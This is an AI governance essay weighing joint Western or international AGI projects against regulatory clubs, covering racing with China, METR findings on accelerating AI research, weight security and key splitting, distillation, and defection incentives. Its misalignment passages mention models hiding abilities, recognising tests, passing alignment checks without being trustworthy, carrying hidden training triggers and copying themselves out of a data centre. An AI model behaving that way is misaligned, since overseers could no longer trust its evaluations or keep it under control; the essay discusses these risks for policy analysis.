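A merger would not end all rivalry, and Forethought expects some racing between teams inside a single project. Governments sometimes encourage such rivalry. The United States, for example, had one laboratory for designing nuclear weapons until 1952, when it founded a second at Livermore to compete with Los Alamos. A merger would probably still reduce racing between its members, but comparing it with today's unregulated market overstates the benefit. Forethought thinks regulation could control much of the racing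 between Western companies without a merger.

### Competition with China

Merging Western developers would not end the race with China. Forethought argued in a 2024 note that the larger the American lead, the less the United States needs to hurry. Pooling chips would increase the lead, while bureaucracy and the loss of independent ideas would reduce it. China might respond by merging its own developers, or by trying to slow the Americans down, for example with a blockade of Taiwan. Forethought found the net effect on racing unclear, but guessed that the race would probably intensify.

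Forethought's later "Intelsat for AGI" plan relies on larger training runs to secure the lead. If the largest runs normally grow about fourfold a year, a run three times larger would come about ten months early, and one ten times larger about twenty months early. If rivals stayed on the old trend, the project could delay release for that whole time. The world would then get the next generation of AI on the original date, after a careful developer had studied it for up to twenty months. If a project with a twenty-month lead delayed release by only two months, that generation would arrive a year and a half early, and safety researchers outside the project would have less time to prepare.

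Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, object to racing for a lead at all. They start from two assumptions that might motivate the United States to race: superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states are rational and put survival first. But if China's leaders reason the same way, they would see an American project close to success as a threat to China's survival and might attack it. They conclude that the assumptions behind the race also make it extremely dangerous, and that it would raise the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of damage to liberal democracy.

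They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side likes mutual restraint best and races only because it fears that the other will. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose, for illustration, that each government values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race by both at 2, and holding back alone at 1. A government should then hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same, so inspections that raised its confidence from 40% to 60% would change its decision. But if it values racing alone at 4 and mutual restraint at 3, it should race no matter how much it trusts the other side.

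The dilemma the two governments face depends on what their leaders believe about the risks. A president who fears losing control of the AI has good reason to prefer restraint, while one who thinks control is easy will want to win the race. The White House's talk of "global dominance" sounds more like the second view. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. But this can only happen if the people in power accept that the danger is real.

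An AI race could lead to war even if no one loses control of a model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. A joint project could make AI development more careful and still leave the world less safe overall if it made a war over Taiwan more likely.

### How long a lead would last

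A lead is useful only for as long as rivals need to close it, and that time may be shrinking. The best public evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an 11-week study that included interviews with about 15 employees. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the present acceleration, about 80% according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), to AI helping with the research.

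The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased them towards finding it.

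Suppose a joint project is six months ahead, meaning that its nearest rival would need six months at the old pace to catch up. If the rival's research has also doubled in speed, it would need only three months. Across METR's range of speedups, it would need between two and five and a half months. The project could pull further ahead if it alone had AI that was good at research. But once the project paused, the rival would keep going at whatever speed its own AI allowed.

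Faster research might also let the project do more each month. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much help researchers must be getting to double the overall pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power, so if only the algorithms account for the doubling, they must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and chips matter equally, labour must increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. New ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which raises the estimate to roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about twelve times.

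If safety research sped up as much as Cotra estimates, researchers could do in three months what used to take thirty. The speedup would probably be smaller. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and whether a model can be trusted is not a question with a clear answer. Some necessary work, such as getting governments to agree on a decision, hardly speeds up at all. The project would also rely on AI to check AI, which is risky if the AI assistants have the fault that the researchers are trying to find.

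### What a project could do with the time

Even a long pause helps only if the project's researchers know how to use it. The main technical worry is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. In August 2026 Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that judgement for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of its safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

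The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic made no redactions to it. The limitations in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) include that models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Together with the November findings, this is worrying because the main reason for thinking the models safe is their limited abilities, which are now growing about twice as fast.

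Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Even when a model scores well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has made it trustworthy or only taught it to pass the tests. A project with three months to spare could repair its monitoring, restrict what its agents can access, and bring in outside experts to attack the model, but it couldn't count on inventing a reliable test for hidden aims. A lead is therefore most valuable for fixing faults that researchers already know how to find. If the missing science takes ten years, the world needs to halt development for that long, and no plausible lead over China would provide that much time.

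### One project and its mistakes

The claim that governments would use a lead for caution is the weakest part of the argument. The leaders of a project that politicians funded to beat China will find it hard to justify stopping. Forethought argued in 2024 that centralising development could make the United States less likely to pause at the crucial time, even with a larger lead. In its later plan for an international project, Forethought also lists bureaucracy as a danger, because incompetence could lead to an AI takeover.

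Slow decisions by a consortium's members make AI development safer if work stops until they agree, but more dangerous if it continues in the meantime. The "Intelsat for AGI" voting rules would have both effects, because a disagreement could block the release of a model but not the training run that produced it. In an emergency, such as a model copying itself out of a data centre, a committee of nine governments could not meet in time, so the engineers would need authority to shut the model down without waiting for approval and explain their decision afterwards.

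A single project also repeats its own errors. In the Soviet Union, one state organisation designed the RBMK nuclear reactor. Tests in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods, which was supposed to reduce the reactor's power, could briefly increase it. The designers knew about the problem but did not fix it in the reactors already running, and in 1986 it contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl. No competing manufacturer was rushing the designers, and none had an interest in exposing the fault.

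More developers mean more chances to build something dangerous, but also more people who might notice. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer's method has a 10% chance of a disastrous flaw, and that any one team of experts has a 30% chance of spotting it before release. A single project that checks its own work has a 7% chance of releasing a flawed model. If five developers each check all five models, there is an 8% chance that at least one flawed model gets through. With one developer and five independent teams of checkers, the chance is less than 2%. Real flaws and checks would not be fully independent, since researchers copy one another's methods. But the example suggests merging development while keeping the checkers independent. Brundage's proposal, under which experts from each member company would attack the others' models, would partly do this. It would work less well once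 those experts had spent years in the same organisation and depended on it for promotion.

### How the three designs compare

A monopoly project would reduce racing the most, as long as the ban on outside training held. If members began to suspect a secret rival, they would be back in the two-team case, where the risk was 50% in the first worked example. Until someone can show that a more capable model is safe, the safety benefit would come more from the ban than from the joint laboratory.

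An allied project has a harder task because it could increase enmity with China as well as the lead over it. If each side knows roughly how advanced the other is, the leader's safety level in the race model is its lead divided by enmity, so a project that increased both by half would be no safer. A lead of 0.2 at an enmity of 0.5 allows a safety level of 40%, while a lead of 0.3 at an enmity of 0.8 allows 37.5%. The allies could try to limit enmity by sharing safety results with Beijing and offering it a stake, as both Belfield and Forethought suggest. Presenting the project as a way to defeat China might raise enmity enough to cancel the safety benefit of even a large lead.

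Forethought's two notes give different answers, although both are tentative. The 2024 note opposes centralising mainly because it would concentrate power, but also gives two reasons to doubt that it would significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover: China would speed up, and governments can regulate several companies. The 2026 note favours an international project because its monopoly would leave more time to manage misalignment and because it would limit the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. On safety alone, the choice between them depends largely on how well one expects Western governments to regulate separate companies. That expectation should be lower in late 2026, when American companies have agreed to police themselves, than it was in 2024.

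A middle-power project adds another developer. While it has far less compute than the leaders, it hardly affects the race because it gives them no reason to hurry. EFAI therefore poses little danger, and it could publish safety research and train future inspectors. If its members funded it well enough to reach the frontier, it would become another close rival and give the leaders a new reason to hurry. The safest policy for such a project would be to promise from the start to follow the strictest limits that the leading developers accept, and to join a merger if one becomes available.

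### A joint project or a regulatory club

In the race model, a common safety rule reduces risk as much as a merger, as long as every team obeys it. If every team has to take full precautions, they all slow down by the same amount, so the most capable team still wins and there is no disaster. Armstrong and colleagues mention such agreements as a way out of the equilibrium. But a team that secretly ignores the rule gains an advantage over those that follow it, so someone has to check that the teams comply.

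The METR studies show how much a regulator may miss from outside. METR had more access than almost any outsider has had, but it still could not search Anthropic's systems freely or use its unreleased models without restriction. The overseers of a joint project would not have to ask for access, and they could stop a run on the day they saw a problem. Acting quickly matters more as research speeds up. If research moves twice as fast, as much progress happens during an 11-week investigation as used to happen in 22 weeks.

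But METR was also able to disagree with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. An Anthropic employee might have reached the same conclusion and kept quiet. A joint project would need the same kind of outside check, and its controllers could more easily refuse one if there were no other developer to show that such checks were possible.

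A regulatory club that bound both the United States and China would be safer than an allied project because it would cover the most dangerous rivalry, which an allied project would leave in place and might make worse. The club would also keep several independent groups of experts at work. A well-enforced monopoly might be safer still if most of the danger came from competition, but it would first need the same kind of inspectors as the club. The clubs that exist in late 2026 are much weaker, since neither Washington nor Beijing has accepted foreign inspection and most testing is voluntary. An allied project that could stop its own training runs might be safer than these existing clubs, despite the added friction with China.

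An inspection regime could also gain a joint project's main advantage by placing evaluators permanently inside each company, with the right to see unreleased models and to report to a regulator without the company's approval. Even Anthropic, which is unusually open, has kept final control over what the public may read, since it could veto METR's October review and redact its November reports.

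## Keeping secrets in a project with many members

A joint project can use its lead to slow down only if nobody steals its model, because a rival with a copy of the weights would catch up immediately without paying for the training. Adding governments increases the number of people who could pass on secrets, though merging companies into the project reduces the number of laboratories to defend.

### What the project has to protect

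The weights are the most obvious target. The American research organisation RAND explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief who has them needs little more than the model's design and enough chips to run it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that the thief could also distribute a version without safeguards. But the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, and a security team has a fair chance of noticing a transfer that large.

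Training methods are much easier to steal than a finished model, because an employee can explain some of the best ones in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance to about a third each year between 2012 and 2023, so stealing a year's worth would help a rival about as much as tripling its chips. The methods would also work for later models, whereas a stolen model goes out of date. But a thief needs chips and engineers to use the methods, so a foreign AI programme might prefer to steal them, while a criminal group might prefer the finished model.

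Data needs protection from tampering as well as theft. Someone who secretly added the right text to the training data could give the model a hidden trigger. The project would have to screen whatever its members contributed, but nobody yet has a reliable way to detect such text.

Evidence of dangerous abilities is harder to handle because the members need to share some of it. A report on how a model broke into a bank's network would help other banks defend themselves, but it would also help attackers. Foreign governments would learn from it that the model was worth stealing.

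The possible thieves include criminals, outside states and the members' own intelligence services, since allies spy on each other. In 2013, documents leaked by the American contractor Edward Snowden indicated that the United States had monitored the phone of Angela Merkel, the German chancellor. Both countries would be founders of Forethought's allied project.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights by December 2025. However, someone leaked Meta's first Llama model online in March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving it to selected researchers, and an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a Mistral model in January 2024. In both cases the developer had given copies to outsiders, and a joint project might likewise have to give copies to its members.

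### Five levels of protection

RAND's 2024 study grouped attackers by their resources and described the security needed to stop each group:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One of the measures required |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Login with more than a password |
| SL2 | A professional with a few weeks and $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops |
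| SL3 | Ten professionals with $1 million, or a disgruntled employee | Access only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | A state's team of 100 with a year and $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | A state's team of 1,000 with several years and $1 billion | A network with no outside connection |

The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind that SL4 is meant to stop. They reserve their largest operations for a handful of targets, and a project to build AGI would surely be one of them. The project would therefore need SL5, which RAND said in 2024 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo has since proposed a national American effort to reach SL5.

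These levels are based on interviews with 32 experts, who agreed about basic precautions but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a great power's best operation.

A task force of security specialists, including staff from frontier developers, is trying to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March, sets out the group's first draft rules. The draft starts with the measures that take longest, such as secure buildings and chips with built-in protection, and focuses on a laboratory close to automating its own research. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can do this in 2027, so the defences might arrive a year or two too late.

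### What secrecy costs

CERN can publish its results because readers would still need an accelerator to run similar experiments, but a project that published a frontier model's weights would give up its lead and any control over who used the model.

Secrecy would also prevent outside researchers from checking the project's work, and many scientists would refuse jobs that stopped them from publishing. Countries left out would have to take the members' word that the models were safe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also describe how strong protection of training methods would affect daily work. At their fourth level of protection, staff would need approval for publications and would report personal relationships. At the fifth, they would face travel restrictions, could not work from home, and might live on site. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that these measures would be expensive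 and would be needed against a great power, but disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the expense.

A compromise is to publish safety research and keep the rest secret, but some safety research also makes models more capable. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, to make models better behaved. It also makes them much more useful, and a company that had kept it secret would have had an advantage for years. The members would need to agree on who decides such cases, preferably before they have a valuable discovery to argue over.

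### More members, fewer laboratories

In its 2024 note on a single Western project, Forethought argued that a merger could both help and hurt security. It would leave fewer security systems that could fail, and the combined project could spend more on each. But the project would attract more determined attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready, and if it were very large it might have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones. Forethought expected the model weights to become harder to steal but more tempting to thieves, and could not tell which effect was larger.

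Suppose that each of five companies has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft is then 41%. A merged project would therefore make a theft less likely unless its risk was more than four times that of a single company. However, a thief who broke into the merged project could get the best work of all five.

The Manhattan Project gives some reason to worry that adding governments makes leaks more likely. Klaus Fuchs, who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. The Americans had relied on the British to vet him. But Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, was also a Soviet source, so keeping the British out would not have kept the secret.

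A closer precedent is Urenco, a uranium-enrichment consortium that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded in the early 1970s. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked for one of its Dutch subcontractors. He saw some of Urenco's most sensitive designs because the partners needed someone to translate them from German into Dutch, a task that a purely national project would not have had. He returned to Pakistan in 1975, ran its enrichment programme, and later supplied the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

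Secrecy also depends on how many people have access to the model's weights. Some experts RAND interviewed thought a developer had to cut the number of people with authorised access to the low tens, though others disagreed. If each of nine founding countries wanted five of its own citizens on that list, the list would have 45 people before the project added the engineers it needed. RAND suggests letting most researchers use a model through restricted software that prevents copying, but this would not satisfy governments that joined in order to hold a copy.

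Training methods need a different defence, because researchers must know them to do their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartments, so that no employee knows everything. This is difficult in a joint project. If Dutch staff worked only on chips and Americans only on training, the Dutch government would be paying for methods it never saw. If every compartment included someone from every member, each government could question its own citizens and piece together the whole. Staff would also eventually go home with what they had learned, and British scientists still had their knowledge after Congress ended wartime atomic sharing.

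Security may also restrict where the project can train. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping each working copy of the weights inside one building, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At one megabyte per second, copying a two-terabyte model would take 23 days, which gives guards time to notice. The limit would not protect a page of code, which could be copied in about a hundredth of a second.

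The limit on data transfers would also obstruct a training run spread over several countries. The sites would have to exchange updates about as large as the model itself, and the draft rules require anything over the limit to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this might make such training impossible. Couriers could perhaps carry disks between Finland and Germany every day, but probably not between Texas and Japan. Forethought wants data centres in several founding countries so that no single government controls them all. This would create more buildings to defend and may limit the largest runs to one site.

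### Splitting the key

Members that don't trust one another can still store a model safely if the project encrypts the weights and splits the key among the members. The key is a long secret number, and without it the encrypted weights are meaningless. In Forethought's allied project, each founder would instead hold part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would take two thirds of the founders. Splitting the key has the same effect and is easier, because a typical key is only 32 bytes long.

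Cutting the key into nine pieces, one for each member, would work poorly. Every member would have to be present whenever the key was used, and losing one piece would mean losing the model. Eight members acting together could also guess the ninth piece on an ordinary computer.

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, gave a method without these faults. Suppose any t of n members should be able to recover the key, s. They choose a prime number p that is larger than both s and n, and a random polynomial of degree t − 1 whose constant term is the key:

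f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹ (mod p)

Here "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by p, and the coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on are random numbers from 0 to p − 1. Member 1 receives f(1), member 2 receives f(2), and so on. Nobody receives f(0), which is the key.

The method works because two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and t points determine a polynomial of degree t − 1. With only t − 1 points, each possible key fits exactly one polynomial through those points, so all keys remain equally likely and no amount of computing power can narrow them down.

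Suppose three members want any two of them to be able to recover the key 7, working modulo 11. They need a polynomial of degree 1, and the random coefficient turns out to be 3, so f(x) = 7 + 3x. The shares are:

- member 1: 7 + 3 = 10
- member 2: 7 + 6 = 13, which leaves 2
- member 3: 7 + 9 = 16, which leaves 5

Members 1 and 2 can find the slope by subtracting their shares: 2 − 10 = −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11. They then subtract the slope from member 1's share to get the line's value at x = 0, which is the key: 10 − 3 = 7. Any other pair would get the same key. Without a second share, member 1 knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1, not its slope. A slope of 0 would make the key 10, a slope of 6 would make it 4, and each of the 11 possible slopes gives a different key. A real system would use a prime with nearly 80 digits instead of 11.

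For the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal, the project would use a polynomial of degree five. Recovering the key would take any six shares, and fewer would reveal nothing about it. The five English-speaking founders therefore could not recover the key on their own, just as they could not carry a vote on a major decision. The project could lose three shares without losing access to the model.

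Splitting the key also protects it well against outside thieves. Suppose a spy has a 10% chance of stealing what each founder holds. If all nine founders held the full key, the spy would have a 61% chance of getting it. If each held one share and six shares were needed, the chance would be about 1 in 16,000. The risk would be higher if the founders all stored their shares on the same brand of device and the spy found a flaw in it.

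Whoever generates the key could secretly keep it. To prevent this, each founder can create a random polynomial and send every founder one share of it. Each founder adds up its nine shares, and the total is its share of a combined key that nobody has seen. The founders should also recombine the key only inside a tamper-resistant device, since anyone who saw it could later open that file without them.

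The more serious limit is that splitting the key protects only stored weights. During a training run, the chips change the weights constantly for months, and in normal use, they read the weights to produce every word. Thiergart and colleagues note that the chips have to work on unencrypted data, so an attacker can try to read it there. Once six founders had approved a run, the government hosting the data centre would have the best opportunity to do this, and it could also seize the site.

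Confidential computing reduces this risk by decrypting data inside the chip and hiding it from the rest of the machine. The experts RAND interviewed strongly favoured it, but in 2024 it was not ready for this use. Thiergart and colleagues found that current commercial chips still fell short. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, the protection depends partly on the computer's main processor. Commercial chips also aren't designed to withstand physical attacks, which a host government is well placed to attempt because the chips are on its territory.

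### Copying a model through its answers

A rival may be able to copy a model's abilities without its weights, through distillation. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. The copy is usually weaker than the original but much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. Developers also often distil their own large models into smaller ones.

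In September 2026 the US government accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (word fragments) since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

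China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. It said distillation was a neutral technique in common use, including by American companies, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext for restrictions. Chen and Li (2026) reported the reply in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, and complained that the agencies had provided no evidence.

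Neither account is fully convincing. The agencies listed models and purposes but published no usage records, and some of their dates conflict with the models' release dates. They said DeepSeek had distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The ministry spent much of its reply defending distillation as normal, which is odd if the companies had not done it. American developers' terms of use forbid customers to build competing models this way, but doing so would be a breach of contract rather than theft of weights.

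A joint project would find it hard to prevent distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. A million questions with answers of 2,000 tokens each would yield two billion tokens, at a cost of $50,000 if the price were $25 per million tokens. If the questions were spread over 10,000 accounts, there would be only 100 per account. Under Forethought's proposal, the project would sell restricted access to countries outside it, including those with the strongest reason to copy its models. Companies in member countries could also copy the models, and their governments might be reluctant to punish them.

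The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers, so that the copies turn out worse. A private company can do that and apologise if it alters a legitimate customer's answers by mistake, but in a joint project, a member whose hospitals received altered answers would suspect its partners of cheating. The project could avoid the problem by keeping its best models for internal research, but then it would have less to sell and the members would get less for their money.

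### What inspectors need to know

A regulatory club can keep secrets more easily because its inspectors need to learn fewer of them. They need to know test results, computing records and perhaps how a model behaves before release, but they don't need a copy of the weights or a full account of how the company trained the model. Evaluators can test a model on the company's own machines and take away only their findings.

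In 1983, countries with uranium centrifuge plants, including Urenco's three owners, solved a similar problem by agreeing to let international inspectors enter the halls at short notice. The inspectors could check that nobody had altered the pipework to make weapons-grade uranium, but they could not see how the centrifuges worked inside. Inspecting an AI developer may require closer access, because searching a model for hidden aims can involve examining its weights directly. Even so, only a few dozen specialists would need that access, compared with hundreds of researchers in a joint laboratory.

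However, inspectors depend on the companies to give them access. By 9 September, according to a Financial Times report that Chen and Li cite, Anthropic had declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute its latest model for testing before release. British officials reportedly feared that American companies were complying with Washington's restrictions. Inspectors who have no legal right of access can lose access for political reasons, even if they have kept every secret.

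| Arrangement | What governments share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly project | In principle, the weights and methods | Rival powers work in the same laboratory |
| Allied project | Use of the models and part of the work | The least careful member can expose the rest |
| Middle-power laboratory | Research it intends to publish | Little protection if it finds something dangerous |
| Regulatory club | Test results and inspection records | Several companies to defend, some less secure than others |

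A club could fix much of its weakness by requiring every developer above the threshold to reach SL4, and later SL5, before a training run. The companies would have to pay for this and would probably need help from their governments, but they would not have to show one another their methods. A monopoly project has only one laboratory to protect but more to lose, since a single theft would end the monopoly. An allied project would be easier to secure than a monopoly project that included both the United States and China, because it can exclude its most likely adversary, though that adversary would then have more reason to steal from it.

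EFAI has little to steal so far, and its openness should help it to recruit. But if it found a training method that made dangerous abilities much cheaper to develop, it would have difficulty keeping the method secret, because it plans to work on public supercomputers, which serve many outside researchers, and has promised open science. Its members could agree now on what they would withhold, and set aside one small, isolated machine for such work. This would cost far less than securing the whole laboratory.

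## Incentives to leave, cheat or seize control

Even a project that keeps out every spy can fail if its own members defect, which means breaking their agreement by leaving it, secretly violating it or seizing the project's assets.

### Four kinds of defection

The mildest form of defection is refusing to pay. In December 2007, thirteen months after the United States signed the agreement to build the ITER fusion reactor, Congress cut that year's contribution from a planned $160 million to less than $11 million, though the United States remained a member.

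Running a secret rival programme is more serious. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then expanded a hidden weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large it was only when scientists from the programme defected.

A member can also leave openly and keep what it has learned. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

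Finally, the country that hosts the shared facilities can seize them or deny its partners their use. In the 1970s Iran lent $1 billion towards Eurodif, a uranium-enrichment plant in France, and acquired an indirect stake of about 10%. It cancelled its uranium order after the 1979 revolution, and when it later changed its mind, France refused to supply it. The host of an AI project could also cut off its partners without sending soldiers. An order to stop serving foreigners, like the American export restrictions of June 2026, would be enough.

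| Defection | In a joint project | In a regulatory club |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to pay | Delays the next data centre or training run | Minor, because inspection is cheap |
| Secret rival programme | A member uses the project's methods at home | The main danger |
| Leaving with what was learned | Staff take home methods, and perhaps weights | Possible, but members share few secrets |
| Seizure by the host | The host gets the chips and perhaps the weights | Does not apply, because nothing is shared |

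A government in a regulatory club could still nationalise an AI company on its own territory, but it would not be taking anything its partners had paid for.

### When a member stays

No court can force a sovereign state to keep its promises, so an agreement lasts only if its members prefer to keep it. Economists have a standard test for this, first devised for cartels in 1983. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) defines a coalition as internally stable if no member can do better by leaving while the others stay together, and externally stable if no outsider can do better by joining.

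In standard models of climate treaties, only two or three countries sign unless they get some extra incentive, because the rest enjoy a better environment without paying for it. A joint AI project can offer such an incentive by letting only members use its models. But if the members slow down, outsiders become safer too without giving anything up. Small coalitions, which can't stop climate change, are less of a problem in AI because the United States and China do almost all frontier training.

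Suppose that the members of an allied project are trying to develop AGI first, and that doing so is worth V. The project succeeds with probability P and gives a member the share s of the prize. If the member left, it would succeed alone with probability q and pay a penalty c. It stays if

sPV ≥ qV − c

The leading country is the hardest member to keep in a consortium, as an example with illustrative probabilities shows. Forethought's proposed "Intelsat for AGI" would give the United States 52% of the equity. If the project has a 90% chance of success and the whole prize is worth V, membership is worth 0.52 × 0.9 = 0.468V to the United States. If the United States would have a 70% chance alone, the penalty for leaving must be at least 0.232V, almost a quarter of the prize, to keep it in. A small founder with 2% of the equity and a 1% chance alone would get 0.018V inside and 0.01V outside,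 so it would stay without any penalty.

The allies could offer the United States more instead of threatening it. A 78% share of the project would be worth as much to the United States as its chance of succeeding alone, and the remaining 22% would still be more than the other founders could expect by themselves. Some division will suit every member whenever their separate chances of success add up to no more than the project's. But in Forethought's plan, votes follow equity, so a 78% share would give the United States well over two thirds of the votes. The allies would do better to offer it extra profit without extra votes.

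Making countries pay to leave can also produce a larger stable coalition, according to Grabisch and colleagues. ITER's members agreed to a similar rule, under which a member that leaves still owes its share of construction costs.

The condition assumes that the other members stay together after one leaves, which may be short-sighted. In some later models, a country deciding whether to leave also considers who would follow it. If the project fell apart without American money, the United States would face fewer rivals and have more reason to leave. It would have less reason to leave if its former partners then joined forces with China.

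### Cheating in a regulatory club

A member of a regulatory club doesn't have to leave to gain an advantage. It can benefit from everyone else's restraint while it secretly trains a forbidden model. If g is the gain from cheating, d the chance of detection and c the penalty, a government complies when

g ≤ dc

If cheating is worth 0.2V and the penalty is 0.3V, the chance of detection must reach two thirds.

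This assumes that a government keeps its gain even if inspectors catch it. If inspectors catch cheating early enough to stop the training run, the government gains only when they miss it. The condition becomes (1 − d)g ≤ dc, and a 40% chance of detection is enough. Inspectors who find violations quickly can therefore miss more of them and still deter cheating.

Inspectors' chances of finding a violation depend on what they are looking for. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study AI chips with a built-in device that can report how the chip is used or enforce limits on it. They suggest that inspectors thoroughly test one finished device in every thousand. Inspectors would then have a 63% chance of catching a country that had tampered with 1,000 devices, and an 86% chance if it had tampered with 2,000. The chance would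 be higher still for a frontier training run, which needs many more devices. But the sample would never include chips from a secret factory. Intelligence agencies would have to find the factory, and they underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme for years.

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement would probably be more stable if chips only reported violations than if they enforced the limits. With reporting alone, a country that learns of a violation can abandon the limits immediately, so the cheat gains only a short lead. With enforcement, a country that secretly found a way around the limits could build a longer lead while chips still held its rivals to them.

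### What these models leave out

Neither condition includes the damage that a race could do. Suppose the United States would restart a race by leaving, with some chance of a catastrophe that destroys the prize. With the numbers above, it would stay even without a penalty for leaving if it put that chance at 33% or more. If it considered a catastrophe as bad as the prize is good, a 14% chance would be enough.

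Aarne and Petrie include this risk in a model of two rival blocs. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, and winning the race is worth W. Losing is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe, which happens with probability r. If the bloc that defects first has a probability p of winning when there is no catastrophe, neither defects as long as

W(1 − r)p < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a bloc would need a 74% chance of winning for defection to be attractive. Aarne and Petrie think quick detection would keep the chance closer to 50%. But the threshold is sensitive to the value of winning, and falls to 56% if winning is worth 2.

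Their analysis has two weaknesses. They write that if r is greater than 1/W, the agreement is stable whatever the chance of winning, but their own inequality requires r to be greater than 1 − 1/W. If winning is worth 4, the risk of catastrophe must therefore exceed 75%, not 25%. They also concede that states would probably prefer defeat by a rival to a catastrophe. If defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74% in their main example falls to 68%.

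The model also shows why a leader might refuse to sign. With a prize of 1.5, a country with an 80% chance of winning would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above 17%. The trailing country could offer the leader concessions, but in AI that country is China, and Washington may not trust the offer.

None of these models accounts for change over time. The gain from cheating probably grows as AGI gets closer. If it rose from 0.2V to 0.4V in the regulatory club while the penalty stayed at 0.3V, a government that expected to keep its gain would cheat even if it were certain to be caught. The penalty might also shrink. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a good reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI continue to gain from trading with states that lack it, which is uncertain. A country whose AI could replace most of its imports would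 lose little from a trade ban.

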